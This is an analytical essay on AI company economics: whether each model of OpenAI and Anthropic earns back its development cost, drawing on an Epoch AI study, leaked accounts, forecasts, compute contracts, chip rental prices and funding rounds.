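A company can spend more on research than its revenue can cover and still have a sound business if each model eventually brings in more than it cost. Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argue that AI companies are already in this position. As Sevilla and colleagues summarize their argument, each model's users pay enough to cover its development, and the company loses money only because it is already developing the next model, which costs far more.

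Suppose a company spends a year developing each model and then sells it for a year. In this invented example, the first model costs $1 billion to develop, and each later one costs four times as much as the one before. Each earns twice its development cost in gross profit.

| Year | Gross profit from the model on sale | Cost of developing the next model | Company's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | $1bn (model A) | -$1bn |
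| 2 | $2bn (model A) | $4bn (model B) | -$2bn |
| 3 | $8bn (model B) | $16bn (model C) | -$8bn |
| 4 | $32bn (model C) | $64bn (model D) | -$32bn |

Models A, B and C cost $21 billion together and earn $42 billion, yet the company loses money every year. If model D cost only as much as model C, the company would make a profit of $16 billion in year 4 instead of losing $32 billion. In general, the company makes a profit when the gross profit from one model is larger than the cost of developing the next. Here each model earns twice what it cost to develop, but the next model costs four times as much.

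The argument also depends on how long customers keep using a model. If rivals overtake each model after six months, model C earns $16 billion, which only just covers its cost. Even if the company then stopped increasing its research spending, it would make no profit. If models last four months, each earns back only two thirds of its cost, so the company loses money however slowly its costs grow.

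### Epoch AI's study of GPT-5

Sevilla and colleagues tested the argument on GPT-5, OpenAI's main model from 7 August to 11 December 2025. They published their study in January 2026 and revised it in March, raising their estimate of inference costs and lowering their estimate of marketing costs. Because OpenAI doesn't report results for individual models, the researchers counted everything the company sold in those four months, including its older models.

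| August to December 2025 | $ billion | Basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 6.1 | Monthly revenue rose from $1bn in July to $1.7bn in December |
| Inference and related computing | 4.3 | The year's inference bill, divided up in proportion to revenue |
| Staff | 1.2 | 40% of the pay of about 3,500 employees, including shares |
| Sales and marketing | 0.5 | 2024 spending, scaled up with revenue |
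| Legal, offices and administration | 0.2 | 1.6 to 2 times the 2024 rate |
| **Left over** | **-0.1** | |

Gross profit was therefore about $2 billion, a margin of about 30%. Other operating costs used up roughly all of it, and Microsoft's 20% share of revenue would have taken another $1.2 billion.

Sevilla and colleagues tested how much errors in these inputs might matter by recalculating the result many times, drawing each cost at random from a plausible range. The gross margin was between 25% and 45% in 90% of the runs. The margin after staff, marketing and administration ranged from -30% to 10%, with a median of -5%. The division of staff pay between research and running models was one of the largest uncertainties. The researchers assigned 40% of it to running models because 40% of computing went to inference, but nobody outside OpenAI knows whether its staff divide their time the same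 way.

They then compared the gross profit with the cost of research. They estimated that OpenAI spent $15 billion on research and development in 2025, a little over half of it on computing. About 35% of the $15 billion, or $5 billion, fell in the four months between the release of o3, an earlier reasoning model, in April and the release of GPT-5. At $500 million of gross profit a month, GPT-5 needed roughly ten months on sale to earn back that $5 billion. OpenAI replaced it after four months, when it had earned back about 40%.

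The April starting date is arbitrary, as noted in the study. Work on earlier reasoning models probably helped GPT-5, so its true cost may be higher, but some of the $5 billion will also help later models. There is also no obvious way to divide the cost of failed experiments among models. But a company that releases a major model every four months and never stops doing research has to recover about four months of research costs from each one. Assigning more of the cost to GPT-6 would make GPT-5 look more profitable and GPT-6 less so, but it wouldn't change whether the company makes money.

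How long a model lasts matters more. When Sevilla and colleagues added GPT-5.2 and its first three months on sale, gross profit rose to about $4 billion and the research cost to more than $7 billion. They thought the whole family of models might break even after another three months.

OpenAI's audited accounts, which leaked three months after the revision, show that research and development cost $19.2 billion in 2025, 28% more than the study assumed. The same 35% share of that cost is $6.7 billion, and a gross profit of $2 billion covers only 30% of it. At the 43% gross margin that the accounts imply, gross profit would be $2.6 billion and would cover 39% of it.

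Apart from research and development, OpenAI's business looks slightly better than in the study. Without those costs, its operating loss was 13% of revenue in 2025. The study leaves out Microsoft's share. If OpenAI's accounts include about $2.6 billion for that share, leaving it out turns the loss into a profit of 7% of revenue. Some of the improvement over the study may only reflect how OpenAI books the cost of serving free users.

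The result was similar in the first quarter of 2026. OpenAI's gross profit was $2.2 billion, a 39% margin on $5.7 billion of revenue. That was 46% of the $4.8 billion it spent on research and development in an average quarter of 2025. The share was almost certainly lower when measured against the last quarter of 2025, because research spending was growing.

Sevilla and colleagues are still fairly optimistic about AI companies. (Epoch AI discloses that it has commercial relationships with several, including OpenAI and Anthropic.) A model that loses money can still attract customers and persuade investors to pay for the next one, which may earn far more. ChatGPT had close to a billion users at the time, out of about six billion people on the internet. Industries with few competitors often have high profits, and customers might find it harder to leave if models kept learning from their work.

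The last of these points matters most for OpenAI. If customers can't easily leave, a model earns money for longer, and a company can recover the cost of developing it even if a rival's model is somewhat better. Having few competitors helps much less while those competitors keep cutting prices.

### The same test on OpenAI's forecast

The table applies the same test to OpenAI's February 2026 forecast by comparing each year's spending on research compute with what the business earns a year later. Its figures use an assumed gross margin that rises in equal steps from 52% in 2026 to 67% in 2030.

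| Year of research | Research compute, $ billion | Gross profit a year later | Left after all other costs a year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 32 | 35 | 8 |
| 2027 | 65 | 71 | 36 |
| 2028 | 121 | 116 | 74 |
| 2029 | 125 | 190 | 136 |

If inference is the only cost counted, OpenAI expected each year's research, from the start of the forecast, to roughly pay for itself within a year, as Altman claims. But the company also has to pay for staff, marketing and equipment, and make payments to Microsoft. After those costs, the research of 2026 would earn back a quarter of its cost in the following year, and the research of 2029 would be the first to pay for itself.

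A one-year lag may be too strict, because some research is useful for longer. Even so, for OpenAI's forecast to come true, research spending has to stop growing, and the business's earnings per dollar of research, after all other costs, have to quadruple in three years.

### Breaking even by cutting research

*OpenAI says it plans to report stunning annual losses through 2028* (Smith, 2025) reported a claim by Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, that the company could break even if it wanted to. OpenAI made much the same claim in April 2026.

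The claim that OpenAI would be profitable without research was wrong for 2025 in terms of operating profit, since the company would still have lost $1.7 billion. The claim was about right in terms of cash, since OpenAI burned $8 billion and spent $8 billion to $11 billion on research compute. But OpenAI would have had to stop nearly all of that computing to break even, and even that might not have been enough, because Microsoft credits paid for part of OpenAI's computing and cutting that part would have saved no cash.

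The claim is more convincing for 2028. OpenAI would have to cut $85 billion from its $121 billion research budget to avoid burning cash that year. The remaining $36 billion would still be more than the $32 billion it planned for 2026. So OpenAI could in principle break even in 2028 and still run one of the largest AI research programmes by 2026 standards. Whether its models could keep up would depend on how much its rivals were spending by then.

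Stopping research completely would be much riskier. In the February forecast, 2028 revenue is $120 billion and costs other than research are $84 billion, which leaves a surplus of $36 billion before research. Suppose OpenAI stopped all research at the start of that year and began losing revenue a year later, and that half of its other costs fell in line with revenue. The other half would stay the same because OpenAI had already reserved the chips and hired the people.

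| Cash flow, $ billion | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue falls 10% a year | 36 | 28 | 21 | 15 |
| Revenue falls 20% a year | 36 | 20 | 8 | -2 |
| Revenue falls 50% a year | 36 | -3 | -23 | -32 |

If revenue fell 20% a year, the surpluses would add up to $64 billion, too little to repay investors even the $82 billion OpenAI expected to burn in 2026 and 2027. If six sevenths of the other costs fell with revenue instead of half, the surplus would last until 2034. OpenAI's ability to live off its existing models therefore depends on how easily it can get out of its computing contracts, as well as on its customers' loyalty.

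### How fast customers leave

No leading AI company has stopped improving its models while its rivals continued, so the evidence on how quickly customers would leave one that did is indirect. Most of it comes from Anthropic, which earns over 80% of its revenue from models no more than six months old. Lorica (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO*, concludes from this that the company can't easily cut research, because doing so might improve margins for a while but could also help competitors.

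That figure is weaker evidence of disloyalty than it looks, because a developer who already buys from Anthropic can switch to its newest model by changing a line of code, whereas moving to OpenAI may require a new contract, a security review and weeks of testing. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) estimates that a lead on benchmarks has a half-life of six to 12 months, while switching costs last longer.

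When Anthropic's models briefly looked worse than OpenAI's in 2026, customers seem to have redirected some of their new spending within a few months. Mowshowitz describes a period when people disliked several of Anthropic's Opus models while OpenAI's Astra impressed them. Anthropic's revenue growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, while OpenAI's rose from 18% to 49%. Anthropic's revenue still increased by more than $5 billion in the third quarter.

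Other causes may have contributed. Mowshowitz mentions claims that customers use less AI in the summer, and Williams (2026), in *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong*, raises the possibility that demand for Anthropic's coding product is nearing saturation. The rough patch was also short, whereas a company that had given up research would fall further behind with every release by its rivals. Lorica notes that many of Anthropic's large customers can cut their spending before a contract ends.

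More of OpenAI's customers are consumers, who may stay longer out of habit. But its share of the consumer market had already fallen sharply by 2025, while it was still spending heavily on research. A loss of 20% a year after research stopped completely therefore looks optimistic, at least for sales to businesses.

### Anthropic as a test

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a prospectus filed in October and amended in November, allows a better test of the argument than leaked figures do. Anthropic started from a position as bad as OpenAI's. Its operating loss in 2025 was more than $8 billion, according to *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill* (Almazora, 2026). On revenue of $4.6 billion, it lost over $1.70 for each dollar of sales, compared with $1.60 at OpenAI.

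Smith reported that in 2025 Anthropic expected to burn cash equal to about a third of its revenue in 2026 and to break even in 2028. Instead, it took in about $3.45 billion more cash than it spent in the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026).

*OpenAI Filed for a Trillion-Dollar IPO* (Ripper, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors in May 2026 to expect a second-quarter operating profit of $559 million on revenue of $10.9 billion. The actual profit was $974 million on revenue of $11.6 billion. MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) notes that this was Anthropic's only profitable quarter of the last seven.

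| 2026 | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's revenue, $ billion | 4.7 | 11.6 | 17.0 |
| Anthropic's computing and infrastructure, $ billion | 3.3 | 5.6 | 9.9 |
| Computing cost per dollar of revenue | $0.71 | $0.48 | $0.58 |
| Anthropic's operating result, $ billion | -1.7 | 1.0 | -0.6 |
| OpenAI's operating result, $ billion | -9.3 | -12.3 | -13.5 |

The third-quarter computing cost comes from Sacra. Anthropic's first-quarter costs and result come from subtracting the later quarters from its totals for longer periods. Computing here includes training new models. By Lorica's figures, Anthropic spent about $2.50 on computing for each dollar of revenue in early 2025, so the computing cost per dollar of revenue fell by four fifths in little more than a year.

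Altman and Amodei claim only that each model earns back its own cost. In the second quarter, Anthropic's models also earned enough to cover the development of their successors, salaries and all other expenses. At least one leading AI company has therefore made a profit, though only for one quarter, as OpenAI hopes to do in 2030.

Anthropic's third-quarter loss of $567 million is poor evidence that its models had stopped paying for themselves. The company mainly blamed computing, which cost about $1.7 billion more than it would have if it had taken the same share of revenue as in the second quarter. But without the $2 billion donation charge, which used no cash, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion, or 8% of revenue, the same margin as in the second quarter.

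The profits may still not last. In the second quarter, revenue grew by 144% and computing costs by only 67%, so Anthropic probably hadn't bought enough computing for what it was selling. It then had to buy more at high prices. Nolan reports that price cuts and discounts also reduced third-quarter revenue by about $600 million. According to Lorica, 5% to 7% of recent revenue came from customers whom Anthropic later found to be breaking its rules or commercial terms. Losing them would cost it about $1 billion a quarter.

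Anthropic's computing bills will also rise steeply. According to MarketWatch, $69.8 billion of its commitments falls due by the end of September 2027. If all of that were a running cost, Anthropic would need about $120 billion of revenue over the year to keep computing at 58 cents per dollar of revenue. At the third quarter's rate, it would bring in $68 billion. Some of the $69.8 billion probably pays for equipment, whose cost Anthropic can spread over several years. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, warns that these commitments would sharply reduce margins if demand slowed, because customers can leave at any time.

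### Why OpenAI's results are so different

In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI took in $7 billion less than Anthropic and spent $6 billion more.

Businesses account for most of the difference in revenue. Smith reported that they provided about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, and Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) attributes the company's lead largely to its early focus on business customers. A business that uses AI to write software may spend thousands of dollars a month on it, while most ChatGPT users pay nothing.

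Free users explain only part of the difference in costs. In the third quarter, OpenAI's total costs were $2.35 for each dollar of revenue, and Anthropic's were $1.03. Even if free users still cost OpenAI about 31 cents per dollar of revenue, as in 2025, they would account for less than a quarter of the gap. OpenAI also works on more products than Anthropic. Smith lists video generation, a web browser, a hardware device and research on humanoid robots, and notes that Anthropic was avoiding image and video generation, which need much more computing.

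Most of the remaining gap is probably research. In 2025, inference and research compute together cost OpenAI roughly $1.30 to $1.45 per dollar of revenue. Anthropic was spending a little more than that in the last quarter of the year. Anthropic's cost then fell to about half a dollar as its revenue soared, while OpenAI planned to spend $1.54 in 2026. (With net booking of sales through cloud partners, Anthropic's third-quarter figure would be about 63 cents instead of 58.)

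Anthropic became profitable because its revenue grew much faster than its computing costs, and it has announced no cuts to research. OpenAI could do the same, and its December forecast of $105 billion in revenue for 2027 assumes something similar. But Anthropic's revenue grew twelvefold in a year, which OpenAI can't expect to match from a much larger base. OpenAI will probably also have to limit its costs, which Anthropic hasn't had to do so far.

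### Amazon and Uber

People who defend OpenAI's losses often compare it with companies that lost money for years before becoming very profitable. Amazon, founded in 1994, made its first annual profit in 2003, after losing about $3 billion in total. Sevilla and colleagues use Uber as their main example of investors' patience. They report that it had 14 years of net losses and an accumulated deficit of $32.5 billion before its first profitable year in 2023.

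The comparison shows that investors will sometimes tolerate years of losses, but OpenAI's are far larger. Its operating loss in the first nine months of 2026 was $35.1 billion, more than Uber's entire deficit. The comparison is also little guide to OpenAI's odds, because it covers only two companies that survived, and many others lost money for years and then failed.

Amazon spent money on warehouses that were useful for many years, and Uber spent it on a network of drivers and riders that was hard for a newcomer to copy. By contrast, Sevilla and colleagues compare leading AI models to infrastructure that loses its value very quickly, because a rival can overtake a model within months.

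Amazon could also cut back without making its existing service worse. In 2001 it closed a distribution centre and laid off about 15% of its staff, and it made its first quarterly profit at the end of that year. If OpenAI cut research as deeply, ChatGPT would work as well as before, but customers would compare it with the next models from Anthropic and Google.

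## Computing contracts and the money to pay for them

OpenAI rents most of its computing power and has committed to renting it for years, so how far it could cut research in a bad year depends on its contracts. Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon and some smaller companies build or lease data centres, fill them with chips and charge OpenAI to use them. These suppliers pay most of the cost upfront, often by borrowing. OpenAI pays them over several years, partly from its revenue and partly with investors' money.

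### The main contracts

*OpenAI* (Rolfes, 2026), a PitchBook note from late April, lists the company's obligations by supplier. The amounts in the table come from that list, but they don't all measure the same thing.

| Supplier | $ billion | Term or size | What the amount represents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 300 | About $60bn a year for five years | Rent for data centres and chips |
| Microsoft | 250 | Not public | Purchases of Azure cloud services |
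| Amazon | 138 | Seven years for the first $38bn | Purchases of cloud services |
| CoreWeave | 22 | To 2029 | Rent for chips |
| Broadcom | 350 | 10 gigawatts | An outside estimate for chips that OpenAI designs |
| Nvidia | 100 | 10 gigawatts | The most that Nvidia offered to invest in OpenAI |
| AMD | 90 | 6 gigawatts | AMD's possible sales to OpenAI |

These add up to $1.25 trillion. Rolfes gives the total as $1.15 trillion, which evidently predates the list and counts Amazon at the original $38 billion. OpenAI has since agreed to spend another $100 billion with Amazon.

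The last three rows make up more than 40% of the sum, but OpenAI has not promised to pay those amounts. Broadcom and OpenAI published no price for their deal, and the $350 billion assumes $35 billion per gigawatt. Nvidia's $100 billion would have gone to OpenAI, and by February 2026 The Manila Times was reporting an investment of $30 billion. Some of the chips may also end up in data centres whose rent is already on the list. The four cloud contracts are much firmer and total $710 billion.

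Microsoft told investors in October 2025 that OpenAI had contracted to buy a further $250 billion of Azure services. Microsoft's backlog, the value of signed contracts it has yet to deliver, then rose from $392 billion to $625 billion in one quarter, according to its *Earnings Release FY26 Q4*. By June 2026 the backlog was $678 billion, 84% more than a year earlier. Microsoft (2026) reported on its July earnings call that the backlog would have grown by 25% without OpenAI.

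Those growth rates set a minimum for what OpenAI still has to buy. The whole backlog was $368 billion in June 2025, so even if none of it was OpenAI's, other customers' contracts can't have grown to more than $460 billion. That leaves at least $218 billion for OpenAI, about a third of the total. Microsoft took in $24.1 billion from OpenAI in the year to June 2026, including its share of OpenAI's revenue, according to CentrumXP's *Microsoft wyjawia, ile zarobił na partnerstwie z OpenAI*, a Polish summary of the annual report. At that rate OpenAI would need at least nine years to use up what it has ordered, so its Azure bills will probably rise steeply.

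Oracle doesn't name OpenAI in its results. Accounting rules let a company report its customers in aggregate, as Cape Fear Advisors explain in *Oracle, Adding It Up*. In June 2025 Oracle disclosed a contract that would bring in more than $30 billion a year from its 2028 fiscal year, without naming the customer. Bank of America estimates that OpenAI accounts for more than half of Oracle's $638 billion backlog, according to the website of Tech Jack Solutions, a consultancy. Half of the backlog is $319 billion, which is consistent with a contract of about $300 billion.

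According to Rolfes, OpenAI has to pay Oracle $60 billion a year from 2027. Payments at that level will probably start later. Oracle (2026) reported that its cloud infrastructure business took in $7.4 billion from all customers in the three months to August 2026, a rate of about $30 billion a year. That revenue would have to triple almost at once for OpenAI alone to pay $60 billion in 2027. *甲骨文电话会* (龙), an account of Oracle's September call with analysts, reports that the company expects about half of its backlog to become revenue within 36 months. If OpenAI's half of the backlog follows the same schedule, OpenAI would pay Oracle an average of about $55 billion a year until the middle of 2029, with the smallest payments first.

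No supplier seems to have published terms that would let OpenAI reduce its purchases. Rolfes writes that the commitments "do not flex downward" but cites no contract. American accounting rules support this view indirectly, because they allow a company to count a contract in its backlog only to the extent that it binds the customer. OpenAI therefore presumably can't leave the Microsoft and Oracle contracts without a heavy penalty. The chip deals are probably easier to slow down, because OpenAI takes the chips in stages.

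A binding contract can still change if both sides agree. OpenAI and Microsoft rewrote their agreement in October 2025 and again in April 2026, when the new terms allowed OpenAI to sell its products through other clouds. Microsoft owns 27% of OpenAI and would lose a great deal if OpenAI failed, so it has more reason to be flexible than a supplier that owns no shares.

### From $1.4 trillion to $600 billion and back up

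OpenAI's own totals for computing vary even more than the estimates of its contracts. The $750 billion is the July figure that Hess reported.

| Date | $ billion | Period | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | 1,400 | About eight years | 30 gigawatts of computing capacity |
| February 2026 | About 600 | Through 2030 | Computing |
| February 2026 | 665 | Through 2030 | Running and training AI models |
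| July 2026 | 750 | Through 2030 | Computing |
| July 2026 | About 856 | 2026 to 2030 | Computing power and infrastructure |

The $600 billion figure leaves out about three years that the earlier $1.4 trillion figure covered, probably the most expensive ones, so the two totals don't show whether OpenAI cut its plans. OpenAI presented the lower figure as a moderation, according to Stan. In the February forecast, research and inference together cost roughly $190 billion in 2030. If that amount then grew by 18% a year, OpenAI would spend another $800 billion from 2031 to 2033, which would bring the total back to $1.4 trillion.

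The two February figures cover the same years but differ by about a tenth. The $600 billion was a round number for the public, while the $665 billion came from detailed projections for investors. The larger figure may also include computing that OpenAI doesn't pay for in cash, such as computing it gets with Microsoft's credits. Neither explanation has been confirmed.

The total rose 43% in five months, from $600 billion to $856 billion, but the $750 billion figure suggests that part of the increase comes from counting a wider category of spending. If the $750 billion measures the same thing as the $600 billion, planned spending on computing rose by 25%, and the remaining $106 billion of the new total is for things like buildings, power supply and equipment.

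It is also unclear whether the $856 billion includes money that partners will spend, but a rough check suggests that OpenAI expects to pay all of it itself by the end of 2030. A company's revenue plus its cash burn equals the cash it pays out. In the February forecast, that came to $859 billion over five years, $194 billion more than the cost of running and training models. For July, only the first and last years' revenue are public. If revenue grows at a steady rate between them, it adds up to about $760 billion, and the $278 billion of cash burn brings the total to about $1,038 billion. Subtracting $856 billion leaves about $182 billion for salaries, marketing and everything else, close to the $194 billion in February.

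### Who pays first

Stan notes that OpenAI's planned spending rose while its forecast cash burn through 2030 fell, from about $305 billion in May to $278 billion in July, and attributes this to partners helping to fund the building work. But the rise in spending is measured from February, when the plan was $600 billion, and forecast cash burn has also risen since then, by about $99 billion. The drop since May may just mean that OpenAI raised its revenue forecast by more than its planned spending.

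Partners' money lowers OpenAI's cash burn in any given year. Suppose a data centre costs $40 billion to build and equip, and a partner offers to build it and rent it to OpenAI for $11 billion a year for five years. The table leaves out electricity, staff and interest.

| Cash flow, $ billion | OpenAI builds it | OpenAI rents it | Partner that builds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before opening | -40 | 0 | -40 |
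| Each of five years | 0 | -11 | 11 |
| **Total** | **-40** | **-55** | **15** |

Renting costs OpenAI more in total, but OpenAI pays nothing until the data centre can earn money. If the data centre opened at the start of 2029, only $22 billion of rent would appear in a forecast ending in 2030. The other $33 billion would fall due over the following three years. OpenAI could therefore reach positive cash flow in 2030 and still owe large sums under contracts signed years earlier.

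Unpaid bills have a similar effect for a shorter time. OpenAI owed Microsoft $3.64 billion at the end of 2025, and Microsoft recorded $6 billion as due from OpenAI on 30 June 2026. If the two figures are comparable, OpenAI used about $2.4 billion more in services than it paid for in those six months.

If OpenAI in this example stopped paying after two years, the partner would have received $22 billion for a building and chips that cost $40 billion, and would have to find another customer for two-year-old chips. The partner's shareholders and lenders bear that risk, and in return the partner charges more than its costs.

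Oracle is much more exposed than Microsoft. 龙 reports that Oracle plans capital spending of $90 billion to $95 billion in its 2027 fiscal year, about as much as the revenue it expects. Customers or other parties will cover some of this, and Oracle expects its own net cash spending to be no more than $70 billion. In the quarter to August it spent $5 billion more than its operations brought in, and it raised $20 billion by selling shares. Simply Wall St's *Oracle’s OpenAI Concerns Put Massive AI Infrastructure Plans Under Scrutiny* raises the possibility that lenders and investors would reassess Oracle if OpenAI delayed or renegotiated its contract. Microsoft had $19.6 billion of cash left in one quarter after paying for its data centres, and nearly 90% of its cloud revenue over the year came from customers other than developers of leading AI models.

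Oracle has started to shift the cost of chips to its customers. It told investors that under most of the large AI contracts it signed early in 2026, customers either pay in advance so that Oracle can buy the chips, or buy the chips themselves and supply them to Oracle. In the summer, it signed more than $30 billion of new AI contracts without needing extra capital. Oracle didn't say whether OpenAI was one of these customers. Under such terms, OpenAI would need the money years earlier than under its older contracts, and its cash burn would rise even if the total price stayed the same.

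Several suppliers have also financed OpenAI directly. Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia all own shares in both OpenAI and Anthropic and sell them chips or cloud services, as The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Silicon Valley’s big money is about to get a lot bigger* reports. AMD gave OpenAI the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares at a cent each. A supplier that invests $30 billion in a customer and sells it $30 billion of chips has in effect been paid in shares. The chips and the sales are real, but the investment is weaker evidence of OpenAI's value than one from an investor with nothing to sell to OpenAI.

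### Falling rents for chips

The price of renting Nvidia's B300 and GB300, two of its most powerful AI chips, fell by 10% under new contracts in November 2026, according to SemiAnalysis data reported in 凤凰网's *英伟达顶尖GPU价格首次“环比下跌”，需求崩了吗？* (2026). This was the first monthly fall on record for most types of contract.

SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which also rents out chips, cut its prices for small groups of Nvidia's recent Blackwell chips from about $15 an hour per chip to between $10 and $12, according to *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell GPU租金最高约35% 并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片* (SpaceX资讯, 2026). Small customers had been paying extra because chips were scarce, and now they pay about the same as Anthropic and Google. The article also cites the data company Ornn's index of actual deals, which shows that by late November the B300 was 24% below its October peak, at $10.87 an hour, and the older H200 had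 fallen 16% to $6.53. Anthropic decided not to renew its rental of about 50,000 H200s, which SpaceX is offering to others from early 2027 for about $5 an hour.

The cause seems to be new supply more than weaker demand. For most of 2026, AI laboratories and big cloud companies reserved nearly all new chips on contracts of up to five years, leaving very few for shorter rentals. Several large blocks of chips will become available in 2027. SpaceX is building 3 gigawatts of capacity, and Nvidia and its partners are adding more than 600 megawatts, mostly for contracts of one to three years. New American export rules have also forced owners to find other tenants for about 300 megawatts that foreign customers had rented. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI*, expects such rules to free up chips for companies like OpenAI and Anthropic in the short term.

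Musk replied that only small groups of chips, up to about 5,000, were getting cheaper to rent. He said large groups with fast connections between the chips, which laboratories need for training, were still getting more expensive. EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX’s Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026) reports his claim that SpaceX's average price was rising. Musk has a reason to say this because he has chips to rent out. But Oracle reported something similar in September, before prices began to fall. It had renewed or re-let every expiring chip contract at 20% above the old price, though most of those chips were at least four years old.

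Prices are also falling from a very high level. In March, Denain and Wu assumed a price of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour for a chip closely related to the H200. The H200 still costs more than twice that after the autumn's fall. OpenAI signed most of its large contracts in 2025, before prices rose. If those contracts fixed a price per chip, OpenAI may well be paying less than the market rate, but the contract prices are secret.

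A buyer with fixed contracts saves nothing on them when rents fall. If OpenAI had rented 100,000 chips for five years at $10 an hour each and the market price dropped to $7.50, it would still pay $8.8 billion a year, while a competitor that waited would pay $6.6 billion for the same chips. The competitor could use the difference to cut its prices or do more research. OpenAI benefits from lower rents only on computing it hasn't contracted for yet, which still includes a good part of what it plans to use by 2030.

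Short contracts are risky too. Rising rents made them very expensive for Anthropic in the third quarter, but when rents fell a few months later, it could hand chips back. OpenAI's long contracts protected it from the rise but stop it benefiting from the fall.

Falling rents would also make it harder for OpenAI to get out of a contract. A supplier loses little by releasing a customer when others are waiting to pay more, as they were in the summer of 2026. But if OpenAI grows less than expected because demand for AI is weak everywhere, rents will probably be low too, and its suppliers will have the most to lose by releasing it.

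### The money raised so far

OpenAI has raised more than $180 billion from about 230 investors, according to PitchBook figures cited in The Philadelphia Inquirer. Before going public, Uber raised roughly $20 billion and Facebook raised $2.4 billion.

Reports differ on how much of this was left at the end of 2025. The usual figure is about $40 billion, but the audited accounts show about $25 billion in cash, almost half of the company's total assets of just over $50 billion. The $40 billion figure probably includes short-term investments, such as government bonds that OpenAI could sell within days. Accountants list these separately from cash, but companies normally count both as reserves. That would leave about $10 billion for customers' unpaid bills, equipment and other assets, which is plausible for a company that rents most of its computing.

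In March 2026 OpenAI closed its largest funding round, $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion. EconoTimes' *Financial Times Reports OpenAI Seeks $20 Billion at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026) describes the sum as investors' commitments. Investors often pay commitments of that size in instalments, sometimes only after the company meets certain conditions, so OpenAI may not have received all the money yet.

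In September OpenAI set out to raise $30 billion in its next round at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, but by the end of October it had cut its target to $20 billion at $1.25 trillion. On 6 November, Deutscher (2026) reported in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* that OpenAI had raised the first $11 billion. A week later CNBC put the total at $15 billion, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026). In December the Financial Times was still reporting about $11 billion, so CNBC's figure may have included promises that investors had not yet signed.

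OpenAI has now given investors more time. *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (Faisal, 2026) reports that one adviser told the Financial Times that no wealthy client had shown any interest, and described "lots of arm twisting" of existing shareholders. Investors complained about how fast OpenAI uses up cash and how little it discloses about its finances (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble*). The timing was also poor because AI shares in general had been falling.

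Anthropic's public offering in November gave investors an alternative to OpenAI. It raised more than $100 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, a quarter less than first expected, and the company's market value has since slipped to $1.4 trillion. OpenAI is asking for a valuation only 11% below that, with lower revenue and far larger losses. Dina reports that an investor in both companies said they "do not deserve to be within 20 per cent of one another".

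OpenAI's own listing has moved from late 2026 to the first half of 2027. In April, Rolfes had predicted a delay, arguing that public investors would want several more quarters of results first. Two investors told the Financial Times that OpenAI might have to list at a valuation below $1.25 trillion unless investors become more optimistic. People who bought shares in the autumn would then have a paper loss from the first day of trading, which may be one reason so few want to buy now.

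OpenAI can also raise large sums by borrowing, and it plans to borrow more. But it has no credit rating from the major agencies. Many pension funds and insurers can buy few or no unrated bonds, and the remaining lenders charge higher interest. If OpenAI had to pay 10% where a rated company pays 6%, a $40 billion loan would cost it an extra $1.6 billion a year. This helps explain why OpenAI lets partners such as Microsoft and Oracle build data centers. They can borrow at lower rates, though they may keep some of the saving.

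### How long the cash lasts

OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027. The table shows how much money would be left after each year under three assumptions. In the last column, OpenAI has to wait until after 2027 for half of the March money.

| $ billion | $40bn at the start | $25bn at the start | $25bn at the start, half the March money |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 40 | 25 | 25 |
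| March 2026 round | 122 | 122 | 61 |
| Autumn round so far | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| Cash burn in 2026 | -45 | -45 | -45 |
| **End of 2026** | **128** | **113** | **52** |
| Cash burn in 2027 | -40 | -40 | -40 |
| **End of 2027** | **88** | **73** | **12** |

Even in the worst of these cases, the money lasts through 2027, though with little to spare, so OpenAI can survive a disappointing autumn round. It would be in serious trouble next year only if investors withheld most of what they promised in March or if it burned cash far faster than it expects.

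The years after 2027 are harder to pay for. The July forecast leaves $193 billion of cash burn for 2028 to 2030, or about $64 billion a year. At that rate, OpenAI's reserves would run out in the first half of 2029, or earlier if most of the burn came in 2028. To cover the whole forecast, it has to raise a further $105 billion to $120 billion, and more to keep any cash in hand.

That is about the size of the March round, or of Anthropic's public offering, so one very successful listing could pay for it. How much the sale would dilute existing shareholders depends on the price. At a valuation of $1.25 trillion, OpenAI would have to sell about 8% of the company to raise $105 billion. At half that valuation it would have to sell 14%, which is still possible, but investors who have just seen the value halve may not want to put in that much.

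### Too little computing or too much

OpenAI ran short of computing in 2025 and Anthropic did in 2026, which gives some support to Altman's view that a shortage is the more likely danger. Oracle's chips were in use 97.9% of the time last summer, and a company that needs a large, well-connected group of them can't get one at short notice. When OpenAI turns customers away, it also loses more than the immediate sales, because some of those customers will switch to a competitor and stay there.

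But a shortage costs less than a surplus of the same size. The 2025 shortage cost OpenAI about $1.7 billion in gross profit. If OpenAI pays Oracle $60 billion a year and a quarter of the chips stand idle, it loses $15 billion a year for as long as the contract lasts. Altman's argument depends on a surplus being much less likely than a shortage. It was much less likely for most of 2026, but this is less clear now that rents have started to fall.

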